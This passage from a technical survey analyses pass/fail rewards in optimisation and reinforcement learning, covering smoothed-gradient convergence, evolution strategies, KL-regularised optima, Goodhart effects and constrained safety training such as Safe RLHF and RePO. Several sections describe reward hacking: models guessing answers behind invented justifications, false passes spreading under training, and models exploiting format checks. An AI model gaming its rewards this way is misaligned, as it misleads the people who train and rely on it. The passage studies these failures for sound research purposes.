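The conditions follow from how sharply a smoothed jump can bend. The jump's slope is at most a constant multiple of γ^(−1/2), and its rate of change is at most a constant multiple of γ^(−1).

- Without noise, a step makes progress if β/γ is small. This ratio behaves like n^(κ − ι), so κ must be below ι.
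- With noise, the error of a step is of order β²/γ², and the gain is β times the squared gradient. The ratio β/γ² has to vanish, which requires 2κ < ι.
- For the gradient to settle, it must change less and less from one step to the next. One step moves θ by up to a multiple of βγ^(−1/2), which changes the gradient by up to a multiple of βγ^(−3/2). This gives 1.5κ < ι.

Reducing the noise also changes the loss surface, by an amount of order 1/n per step. That change must be small compared with βₙ, which requires ι < 1. The theorems as stated allow ι = 1, but the printed proof does not cover it. Setting ι = 0.9 and κ = 0.4 meets every condition. With these values, noise that starts at σ = 1 falls to 0.16 after 10,000 steps and 0.063 after a million.

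Andrieu and colleagues improve on Gupal and Norkin by dropping the assumption that the iterates stay in a bounded region and by using Gaussian noise, which allows weaker conditions on the step sizes. Their theorems also cover a second kind of smoothing, which averages exp(−loss) and takes minus the logarithm of the result. In that version, the optimiser draws points around θ, weights each one by exp(−loss), and moves θ towards the weighted mean.

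They test this second version on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothes. The task is to learn a linear score that ranks t-shirts above everything else. Each pair of a t-shirt and another item contributes 1 to the loss if the score orders it wrongly and 0 otherwise. With ι = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, the loss levelled off within about 1,000 iterations in ten runs. The implementation estimated the weighted mean from 1,024 draws and rescaled the loss at every step, and the theorems cover neither. The task is also an easy case for a discontinuous objective, because the loss is an average over hundreds of millions of pairs. A small change in the score usually reorders some of them, so the loss behaves much like a graded one.

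### Convergence without progress

The theorems show that the gradient of the *smoothed* loss at θₙ tends to zero. They give no convergence rate and don't show that θₙ itself converges. A companion theorem shows that every local minimum of the original loss is the limit of some sequence along which the smoothed gradient tends to zero. So if θₙ converges, its limit could be a local minimum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is.

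Andrieu and colleagues prove a stronger result for convex losses, that the sequence converges to the minimiser. But a pass/fail loss is bounded, and a convex function that is bounded over the whole space must be constant, so this result never applies to a pass/fail loss that takes both values.

The general guarantee is nearly vacuous on a plateau. If the agent in the running example takes the action θ itself, and only the optimiser adds noise, the smoothed gradient at any fixed distance below the cut-off goes to zero as σ shrinks. An iterate that never moved would therefore satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

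The actual recursion does hardly better. With ι = 0.9, κ = 0.4, c₁ = c₂ = 1 and exact gradients, the first step from a distance of 4 below the cut-off moves θ by 0.00013, and all later steps together add less than 0.00001. The iterate converges and its gradient tends to zero, but it remains 3.9999 below the cut-off with a loss of 1. From a distance of 2, it moves only about 0.11 in total, even over infinitely many steps. Larger constants could move it past the cut-off, but the conditions restrict only the exponents, and suitable constants depend on the starting distance from the cut-off, which the designer doesn't know.

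The theorem's conclusion holds for this endpoint. Glasmachers (2017), in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*, notes that a point inside a plateau is a local optimum under the usual definition, since nothing in its neighbourhood is better. Every parameter value strictly below the cut-off is therefore a local minimum of the pass/fail loss.

### Finding the first pass

A different algorithm can't avoid this problem if pass or fail is all the information it gets. Let v be the probability that one trial passes. With independent trials, the average number needed for the first pass is 1/v, and N trials contain a pass with probability

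1 − (1 − v)^N ≤ Nv.

Adapting the search to earlier results helps little before the first pass, because a run of failures looks the same wherever the pass region is. Suppose the region is equally likely to be any of 1/v cells. A search that never repeats a cell needs (1/v + 1)/2 trials on average, and no method can do better. Random sampling with repeats needs 1/v on average, so avoiding repeats saves at most about half the trials.

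A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 settings. If the lock only opens or stays shut, random guessing takes 10,000 tries on average, and trying each code in order takes about 5,000. If the lock also displayed the number of correct digits, changing one digit at a time would find the same code in at most 37 tries, because each attempt would show whether the last change helped.

The bound applies only when nothing else guides the search. For a trained policy, v is the policy's chance of passing, not the share of all possible outputs that pass. A pretrained language model with a 1-in-20 chance of solving a problem needs about 20 attempts, even though correct answers are a tiny fraction of all possible texts. If the model's chance on another problem is one in a million, a better gradient estimator won't help until an attempt passes.

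### Evolution strategies and ranks

Some evolution strategies weight each perturbed copy of the parameters by its score, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If four copies score 1, 2, 3 and 100, the rescaled scores are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. The best copy gets by far the largest weight, and the other three get almost the same weight as each other.

*Rank-based* methods use only the order of the scores, so these four copies have the same effect as copies that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The simplest such method is the (1+1) evolution strategy that Glasmachers analyses. It keeps one parent m and a step length σ. Each round, it draws one offspring from a normal distribution around m, which replaces the parent if it is at least as good. The method then lengthens σ after a success and shortens it after a failure, at rates that cancel out when one offspring in five succeeds. CMA-ES, a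 more advanced method, uses a population and also adapts the shape of the distribution, so that it takes longer steps in directions that have improved the score.

Replacing the underlying score s with 10s, s³ or exp(s) leaves the order of any two outputs unchanged, so a rank-based method with the same random draws goes through exactly the same sequence of parameters. Glasmachers points out that rescaling the objective can still destroy the Lipschitz property, which makes the Lipschitz assumption a poor fit for these methods. He instead measures progress by the volume of the set of better points, which doesn't depend on the scale. His convergence results cover some discontinuous objectives, so jumps alone don't rule out convergence.

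A threshold loses ranking information because it gives the same value to outputs that had different scores. Eight copies with different scores can be ranked in 40,320 ways, but eight pass/fail verdicts can form only 256 patterns, and if every copy fails, the verdicts provide no ranking. In the running example, half of all offspring improve on the parent's underlying score, wherever the parent is. After thresholding, a parent at distance 4 with σ = 1 produces a strictly better offspring only about once in 32,000 draws. Glasmachers excludes plateaus from his analysis of the (1+1) strategy.

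On a plateau, the outcome depends on how the algorithm treats ties. Suppose a success multiplies σ by 1.5 and a failure by 0.90, which balances at one success in five. There are two natural rules:

- **Ties count as successes**, as in the version that Glasmachers prints. Every failed offspring then replaces its failed parent, and after ten rounds σ has grown from 1 to 58. The search becomes a random walk with ever longer steps. If everything above h passes, it usually crosses the cut-off within a few dozen trials. If the pass region is a narrow interval, the steps soon become too long, and the chance of hitting it drops by roughly a third with each further tie.
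- **Ties count as failures.** The parent stays where it is, and after ten rounds σ is down to 0.36. At distance 4, the chance that the next offspring passes is then about 10⁻²⁸, compared with 0.00003 at the start.

When all copies tie in a population method such as CMA-ES, their ranking is arbitrary and the update is random. Once some copies pass and others fail, the ranking is informative again, and the method can move towards the copies that passed. Thresholding therefore does the most harm when nearly all copies pass or nearly all fail.

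### Finite decision problems

Some guarantees are stronger if the task has finitely many states and actions and the policy is a table giving the probability of each action in each state. Jumps in reward between actions then don't matter, because no distance is defined between actions and so there is no slope to bound. In a one-step task with a pass/fail reward, for example, the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities of the passing actions, which is a smooth function of the table.

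In longer tasks, the expected reward can still jump as the *policy* changes. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, study tasks in which later rewards count as much as early ones, as is usual in language-model training. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in its current state and receive 0, or leave and receive −1. A policy that never leaves has a value of 0, but one with any fixed positive probability of leaving at each step will eventually leave, so its value is −1.

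Lee and Ryu prove that such jumps occur only at the boundary, where some action has zero probability. A softmax output gives every action a positive probability, so training with one never reaches the boundary. If all rewards are non-negative, as pass/fail rewards are, the value is also continuous at the optimal policies, and policies with only positive probabilities can get arbitrarily close to the best value. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) shows that jumps also occur only at the boundary when the objective is the long-run average reward.

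The guarantees here do reach the optimum, but the speed can depend on how rarely the initial policy takes the best action. For *natural* policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, the 2025 paper bounds the remaining gap to the optimum. In a one-step task with a single correct answer, the bound after k updates is

(log(1/p)/η + 1)/(k + 1),

where p is the initial probability of the correct answer and η is the step size. The dependence on p is only logarithmic, because each update multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^η.

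Ordinary softmax policy gradient is much more sensitive to p. Its update to the correct answer's parameter is proportional to that answer's current probability, so a rare answer gains slowly. With η = 1, exact gradients and equal initial probabilities for all answers, the numbers of updates needed to bring the correct answer to a probability of one half are:

| Initial probability p | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
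|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 | about 1,000,000 |

Long tasks can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct discounted tasks in which the ordinary method needs at least

(1/η) · |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

updates, where |S| is the number of states, γ is now the discount factor and c is a positive constant. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ). This happens even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy.

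With exact gradients, the natural method also needs the value of every action, including actions that the policy almost never takes. For the version that learns from samples, Lee and Ryu assume a simulator that can try any action in any state, and their bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of actions. If only one of a million possible answers is correct, finding it still takes on the order of a million trials, and seven or fourteen updates are of little help until then.

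## Theory: which behaviour a threshold makes optimal

An optimiser that always found the policy with the highest expected reward could still learn unintended behaviour, because a thresholded evaluation can make that behaviour optimal even when the cut-off is in the right place.

### Staying close to the limit

Imagine a machine that is safe at settings of 5 or more, where each unit above 5 lowers the quality of its work by one unit. The designer uses the reward

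r(a) = 10 − a if a ≥ 5, and 0 otherwise.

The best single action is a = 5, exactly at the limit. Any higher setting lowers quality and earns no reward for the extra safety.

An agent whose actions vary has to keep some distance. If its actions follow a normal distribution with mean θ and spread σ, the expected reward is

J(θ) = (10 − θ)Φ(z) − σφ(z), with z = (θ − 5)/σ.

Raising θ slightly lowers the quality of every passing action, and these are a share Φ(z) of the total. It also lifts some failing actions over the limit, where each earns 5. The two effects balance when Φ(z) = 5φ(z)/σ, which gives these optima:

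| Spread σ | Best mean | Actions below the limit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.26 | 10% | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 5.85 | 4.5% | 3.92 |
| 0.1 | 5.24 | 0.7% | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 5.03 | 0.06% | 4.96 |

The margin comes entirely from the noise and shrinks with it. If training can also change σ, the expected reward improves as σ falls, so the optimal policy has no spread and no margin.

A thin margin is harmless if the limit is exactly right and conditions never change. But if the machine actually becomes unsafe below 5.1, the policy with σ = 0.01 acts unsafely almost every time, while the one with σ = 0.5 does so about 7% of the time. And if the agent trains with σ = 0.1 and then works in rougher conditions where σ is 0.5, its mean of 5.24 is too low, and 31% of its actions fall below 5.

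A heavier penalty for failure increases the optimal margin only modestly, and by very little when σ is small. If each failure earns −45 instead of 0, the drop at the limit grows from 5 to 50. The best mean then rises from 5.85 to 6.36 with σ = 0.5, but only from 5.033 to 5.039 with σ = 0.01. A designer who needs a particular margin has to build it into the cut-off, reward it directly, or impose it as a constraint. The gated reward of Orme and colleagues rewards margin directly to some extent, since extra safety above the gate still earns something.

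### All-or-nothing gambles

A threshold can also change how much risk is optimal. Consider a gambler with 50 units who needs 100 and can only bet on red at American roulette. Each bet wins with probability 18/38 and pays even money. If the reward is 1 for reaching 100 and 0 otherwise, the chance of success depends on the size of the bets:

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 100 before 0 |
|---|---|
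| 50 | 47.4% |
| 25 | 44.8% |
| 10 | 37.1% |
| 5 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

The house keeps 5.3% of every stake on average. Unit bets take about 940 spins to reach either ruin or the target, so the house edge accumulates over far more bets. Dubins and Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that *bold play* is optimal in unfavourable games of this type. Under bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

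If the reward were the final amount of money, the gambler would do best not to play, because a single bold bet leaves 47.4 units on average, less than the 50 already held. With the threshold, ending with 50 units earns the same reward as ending with nothing, so not playing is no longer optimal.

The same threshold makes caution optimal when the odds are favourable. If each bet won with probability 20/38, a gambler making unit bets would reach 100 about 99.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for a single large bet. Similarly, in the running example, more spread helps only when the mean is below the cut-off.

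Suppose a program can use one of two methods. The first always scores 70 out of 100. The second scores 90 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 27. If training rewards only passing, a pass mark of 80 makes the second method optimal because the first never passes. A pass mark of 60 makes the first optimal because it always passes. A reward equal to the score would favour the first method, which has the higher average. A demanding pass mark can therefore make results worse on average, especially on tasks where reliable methods fall just short of it.

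### Indifference among accepted outputs

A pass/fail reward gives a model no reason to prefer one accepted output over another. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies this to models rewarded only for a correct final answer. A model that guesses the correct answer and then invents a justification earns as much as one that reasons soundly. Under such a reward, a policy that always reaches the correct answer by guessing is optimal.

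In language-model training, the penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref usually uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more weight to answers that were rare at the start. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

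where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

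With a pass/fail reward, the exponential is e^(1/β) for every accepted answer and 1 for every rejected one. This scales the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the starting model.

Suppose the starting model gives good answers to a prompt 60% of the time, false passes 5% of the time and failing answers 35% of the time. As β approaches zero, the failing answers disappear and the other two groups keep their ratio of 12 to 1. False passes rise to at most 5/65, or 7.7%, of answers.

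A graded score has no such limit if it overrates the false passes. Let it give 0.8 to good answers, 1.0 to false passes and 0.2 to failing answers:

| Penalty strength β | False passes, pass/fail reward | False passes, graded reward | Failing answers, pass/fail reward | Failing answers, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 18% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% | 38% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
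| 0.05 | 7.7% | 82% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The comparison reverses if the graded score rates false passes slightly below good answers. If false passes score 0.7 and good answers score 0.8, the share of false passes at β = 0.05 falls to 1.1%, while the pass/fail reward leaves it at 7.7%. Whether it is better to reward all passing answers equally therefore depends on how the graded score ranks them.

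The result also depends on the starting model. On a harder prompt, where the starting model produces 1% good answers, 5% false passes and 94% failing answers, the optimum under the same pass/fail reward contains 83% false passes. The optimum again preserves the starting model's proportions among accepted answers, and five in six of those were already false passes.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why by splitting the KL penalty into three parts. The first depends only on the current pass rate z and the starting pass rate q. The second measures changes in the proportions among accepted answers and has weight z, and the third does the same for rejected answers with weight 1 − z. Changing the proportions within either group adds to the penalty without adding reward, so the optimal policy keeps the starting proportions.

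Without the KL penalty, every policy that produces only accepted answers has an expected reward of 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a policy that always repeats one accepted answer therefore ties with one that keeps the full variety of the starting model. Even a small penalty breaks the tie in favour of what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the starting model restricted to accepted answers. Of all the fully accepted policies, it has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. For any β above zero, however, the optimal policy still gives failing answers some probability. In the first example, a 99% pass rate requires a β of about 0.25.

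GRPO leads to the same proportions by a different calculation. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so when a share p of the answers passes, a pass counts as √((1 − p)/p) and a failure as −√(p/(1 − p)). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the optimal policy for each round of GRPO without clipping, the usual cap on how far one update can move the policy. This optimal policy again multiplies each answer's starting probability by one factor if it passes and another if it fails.

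These factors depend on the current pass rate, so GRPO can raise the pass rate further than the plain objective with the same β. In the first example with β = 1, the plain optimum has a pass rate of 83%. Exact GRPO rounds would raise the pass rate from 65% to 94% and then to 99%. False passes would rise to 7.2% and then to 7.6%, still below the 7.7% limit. Mroueh proves, under mild assumptions, that the pass rate converges to a value above the starting one. The pass rate counts all accepted answers, so the gain includes false passes.

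### Why training can end up elsewhere

These calculations assume that training can set the probability of each answer separately. A neural network produces all its answers from shared parameters and may be unable to represent the filtered model. When it cannot, Dymetman argues, lowering β tends to concentrate the policy on a few accepted answers instead of preserving the relative probabilities of all accepted answers.

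One of Dymetman's examples has five possible answers, of which the first three pass. Their starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Consider two imperfect policies:

- One passes 93% of the time and keeps the three accepted answers in their original proportions.
- The other passes 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time.

If training could reach only these two, the second would score higher for every β below about 0.064, because its extra five percentage points of pass rate would then outweigh its larger KL penalty. If the third answer were a false pass, lowering β would raise its frequency from 33% to 88%.

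The learning rule can also change the proportions, even without sampling noise. In the earlier prompt with 60% good answers, these might be sixty different answers with a probability of 1% each, alongside one false pass with 5% and thirty-five failing answers with 1% each. Ordinary softmax policy gradient favours answers that are already common, so the false pass initially gains five times as fast as any good answer. With small, exact steps and no KL penalty, it makes up about 77% of all answers by the time the pass rate reaches 95%.

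Natural policy gradient avoids this because it multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. At a pass rate of 95%, false passes would make up only 7.3%. Both methods have the same objective, and neither is inherently biased towards false passes. If the most common accepted answer had been a good one, the ordinary method would have reduced the share of false passes instead.

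*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of concentration to maximising expected reward and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. If every answer counts as a separate outcome, all 61 accepted answers in the example would become equally likely, and the probability of the false pass would fall to 1.6%. On a prompt with many different false passes and only one good answer, this correction would make things worse.

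Finite batches add random drift. If an accepted answer is overrepresented in a batch by chance, training reinforces it more, which makes it more common in the next batch. A KL penalty pulls the proportions back, but only weakly when β is small. In the example, a model that always gives the false pass has a KL divergence of 3.0, and the filtered model has a KL divergence of 0.43. With β = 0.01, their penalties differ by only 0.026, compared with a reward of 1 for a pass.

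### Small changes that switch the optimum

When several policies tie, a very small change in the reward can decide between them. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives a minimal example in which an agent moves along a line and earns c times its position x. The agent should go right if c is slightly above zero and left if c is slightly below. Changes in c that don't cross zero have no effect on the best direction.

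In Xu's analysis of the general case, if no reward value changes by more than δ, the optimal value of any action changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A small change in reward therefore has a limited effect on the value of the best policy, but it may greatly change the policy itself. For example, if two answers both earn 1, a bonus of 0.001 for one makes it the only optimal choice. With ten tied answers, a policy that chose equally among them would have to move 90% of its probability to the answer with the bonus.

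Pass/fail rewards make such ties common because they give every accepted answer the same reward. Xu notes that designers can use this sensitivity deliberately. In a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, a correct answer loses 0.0003 for each token it is over or under a target length. An answer that misses the target by 100 tokens loses only 0.03, but this is enough to make the target length optimal among correct answers. An accidental bonus of the same size, for example from a small bias in a second reward model, would also determine which correct answers are optimal.

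A KL penalty turns the switch into a gradual change. At the optimum, a difference of δ in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(δ/β). If δ is 0.01, the factor is 1.1 with β = 0.1 but about 22,000 with β = 0.001. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random, has the same effect with all actions equally likely as the reference. Xu proves that, with a bonus of weight α, the policy moves by at most

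δ/(2α(1 − γ)),

measured as the amount of probability that changes place. For a single-step task with α = 0.1, a reward change of 0.01 moves at most 5% of the probability. The price is that the policy continues to choose worse actions some of the time.

This bound is less helpful if the designer moves a cut-off. Xu measures a change by its largest effect on any reward value, and moving a cut-off even slightly can remove an output's entire reward. Suppose the machine from the first example has only two settings, 5 and 7, which earn 5 and 3. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 5.01 reduces the first reward to zero, so the optimum jumps to 7. Even with an entropy bonus with α = 1, the probability of choosing 5 falls from 88% to 5%. If every setting were available, the optimum would only move to 5.01.

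A KL penalty can still help when the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. If 65% of its answers pass and 0.1% lie between the old cut-off and the new one, raising the cut-off moves only 0.15% of the filtered model's probability. The size of this shift depends on how often the starting model's answers fall between the two cut-offs.

Xu also reports an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. Two training runs used the same data and differed only in a slight modification of the reward model for safety, but their results on safety and human-value benchmarks differed widely. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the size of the change in reward is unclear. Xu acknowledges that random variation in training can also produce differences between runs.

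### What a bounded reward prevents

A pass/fail reward can never exceed 1, however wrong the underlying score is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows why this cap can matter, using a score U = V + X, where V is an output's true usefulness and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors make the score heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no improvement in average usefulness.

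The construction gives slightly more weight to outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. Raising the chance of scores above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ increases a policy's average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024. A pass/fail reward could rise by at most 0.012 whatever the errors were, because its average can't increase by more than the amount of probability moved from failing to passing outputs.

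A simpler error makes it possible to compare the two rewards directly. Let usefulness follow a standard normal distribution, and let one output in 1,000 receive 100 extra points by mistake, independently of its usefulness. With the score as the reward and β = 10, 96% of the optimal policy's outputs contain the error. Raising β to 20 reduces this to 13%, but then average usefulness is only 0.05 above the starting model's. With a threshold and a very weak KL penalty, the optimum is the filtered model:

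| Cut-off | Errors among accepted outputs | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

A cut-off of 2 achieves far more usefulness than the graded reward in either case. But the advantage disappears as the cut-off rises, because fewer outputs are useful enough to pass, while large errors still let others through. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for errors that are independent of usefulness. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than usefulness, the average usefulness of accepted outputs returns to its starting value as the cut-off goes to infinity. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and usefulness has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

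Independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, only outputs of middling usefulness have errors. Selecting for ever higher scores then returns average usefulness to its starting value of zero, even though the errors have light tails.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails, though one case was ambiguous. The heavy-tailed failure is worth guarding against, but their evidence does not show that it is common in current language-model training.

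A reward function needs a maximum to protect against extreme errors, but it can still be continuous. A designer can cap the score at 2 and leave it graded below that, so that failing outputs still receive usefully different rewards. The cap must apply to each output separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting only the average reward doesn't help, because a few extreme outputs can still raise the average with almost no increase in KL divergence. Caps also discard useful information when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose reward is the same for a large loss and a ruinous one.

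For some requirements, pass or fail fully describes what the designer wants. Mroueh lists matching the known answer to a mathematics problem, passing a set of unit tests and following a required format. Partial credit can be misleading in these cases. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a program that returns the same value for every input may earn most of the reward without solving the problem. Under an exact check, that program gets no reward if it fails even one test. A model can still pass an exact check without doing what the designer wants, and Mroueh cites earlier work in which models exploited verifiable format constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

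## Theory: guaranteeing that a limit is respected

A threshold doesn't have to be part of the reward. A designer can instead have training maximise one quantity, such as helpfulness, while keeping another, such as harmfulness, under a limit. If r is the reward of an output, c its cost and d the limit, the *constrained problem* is to

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d.

The cost can be a graded score, so outputs on both sides of the limit still show the optimiser which direction is better.

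### The multiplier method

The standard method combines reward and cost in one objective,

L(θ, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d),

where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0 sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violation. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy produces a batch of outputs, and the evaluations assign a reward and a cost to each.
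2. With λ held fixed, the optimiser moves θ to increase the average of r − λc.
3. The optimiser replaces λ with max(0, λ + α(ĉ − d)), where ĉ is the average cost of the batch and α is a step size.

Dai and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models as Safe RLHF, with one learned model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the constrained problem is equivalent to finding the policy that does best against the worst multiplier. The result requires *Slater's condition*, meaning that at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit.

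The multiplier can oscillate because it responds to accumulated violations. Suppose a policy has a single parameter x, its reward and cost both equal x, and the limit is 0. The solution is x = 0 with a price of λ = 1. If training starts at x = 0 and λ = 0 and takes very small steps with α = 1, then after time t

x = sin t and λ = 1 − cos t.

The multiplier λ reaches its correct value of 1 when x is furthest over the limit. Because the cost is still too high, λ keeps rising to 2, which pushes x down to −1, and the cycle repeats. The policy breaks the limit half the time, although its average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.

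*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that the two updates together behave like a damped oscillator, whose damping depends on the curvature of the reward and constraint functions. The example has no curvature and so no damping. The paper's remedy is to add terms to the multiplier λ for the current violation and its rate of change. In the example, adding 2x to λ makes x peak at 0.37 and return to 0 without crossing it.

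Keeping λ fixed avoids the oscillation but may miss the solution. Raising x always improves the penalized objective when λ = 0.9, and lowering x always improves it when λ = 1.1. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) likewise note in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed coefficient is generally not guaranteed to solve the constrained problem.

### Average cost and the chance of violation

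Suppose a model gives ninety answers with a cost of −1 and ten with a cost of +5. The average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0, but 10% of the answers violate it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation*. In one of the paper's experiments, the starting model had an average cost below the limit, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with an average-cost limit did not make the model safer, since it already met the limit.

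A *chance constraint* limits the probability of violation instead. For a task with time points 0 to T, it requires

P(every state from 0 to T is safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

This probability is the average of an indicator that drops from 1 to 0 as soon as one state is unsafe. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive its gradient for an episode that starts in a safe state:

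∇P = E[G Σ ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)],

where G is 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the actions taken. This is the score-function estimator with a pass/fail reward for the episode, and it has the usual difficulty with rare events. If one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, a batch of 50 contains no unsafe episode 95% of the time, and so gives no information about how to avoid one.

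An average-cost limit can guarantee a chance constraint if it is strict enough. Let the cost be the share of time spent in unsafe states. With 100 time points, an unsafe episode has a cost of at least 0.01, so an average of at most 0.0005 ensures that no more than 5% of episodes are unsafe. But this limit also rules out many acceptable policies. If 2% of episodes are unsafe and each spends half its time in unsafe states, the average cost is 0.01, 20 times the limit. Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper bounds the reward lost by using the stricter limit by λ̂δT/(T + 1), where λ̂ is the optimal multiplier for the stricter problem. The bound assumes that the parameters can represent any policy.

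### Surrogates for the chance constraint

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes how a limit on CVaR can replace one on average cost. The average of the worst α is at least as large as the smallest cost among them. So if CVaR is at most 0, no more than a fraction α of outcomes can have a cost above 0. The converse is false, as three sets of 100 answers show:

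| Costs | Average | Share above 0 | CVaR, worst 20% | Average excess over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at −1, 10 at +5 | −0.4 | 10% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 90 at −1, 10 at +0.1 | −0.89 | 10% | −0.45 | 0.01 |
| 97 at −1, 3 at +50 | 0.53 | 3% | 6.65 | 1.5 |

All three satisfy a limit of 20% on violations, but only the middle one satisfies the corresponding CVaR limit. CVaR depends on the size of violations, which is an advantage if a cost of 50 is really worse than a cost of 0.1.

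A CVaR gradient uses only the worst outcomes in each batch, about three when α = 0.05 and the batch size is 64. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a smooth bound based on the mean μ and standard deviation s of the cost. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most 10% of outcomes exceed 0 if μ + 3s ≤ 0, whatever the distribution. The bound is conservative, since μ + 1.28s ≤ 0 would be enough for normally distributed costs.

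Meeting a tail limit may also reduce reward too much. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines 38 training runs on simulated navigation among dense hazards and finds that the return collapses before the tail reaches the limit. In those tasks, safe episodes earned little or were too rare. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, so its method controls the tail only as well as the reference model does.

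### Penalising only the excess

The strictest requirement is a cost c of at most 0 for every response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks, which is why much earlier work limits the average cost instead. Peng and colleagues' method, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), keeps the strict requirement. It subtracts λE[max(c, 0)] from the objective, so a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one.

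No policy can make the average excess negative, so Slater's condition fails and RePO never lowers λ. Each update adds a multiple of the current average excess to λ. In theory λ can grow without limit, so that any remaining violation eventually outweighs any reward, but in practice Peng and colleagues cap it. Even without a cap, ordinary sampling couldn't rule out harmful responses completely, because a language model gives every possible response some probability.

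Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two models, scoring costs with the same cost model that they used in training and separately asking GPT-4 to judge safety:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | supervised only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
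| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost well below 0, but 23% of its responses still violate the limit. RePO reduces this to 8.5%, which is a large improvement but still far from the strict requirement. The two safety columns use different sets of prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure the cost model's error.

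### HC-RLHF: a test before release

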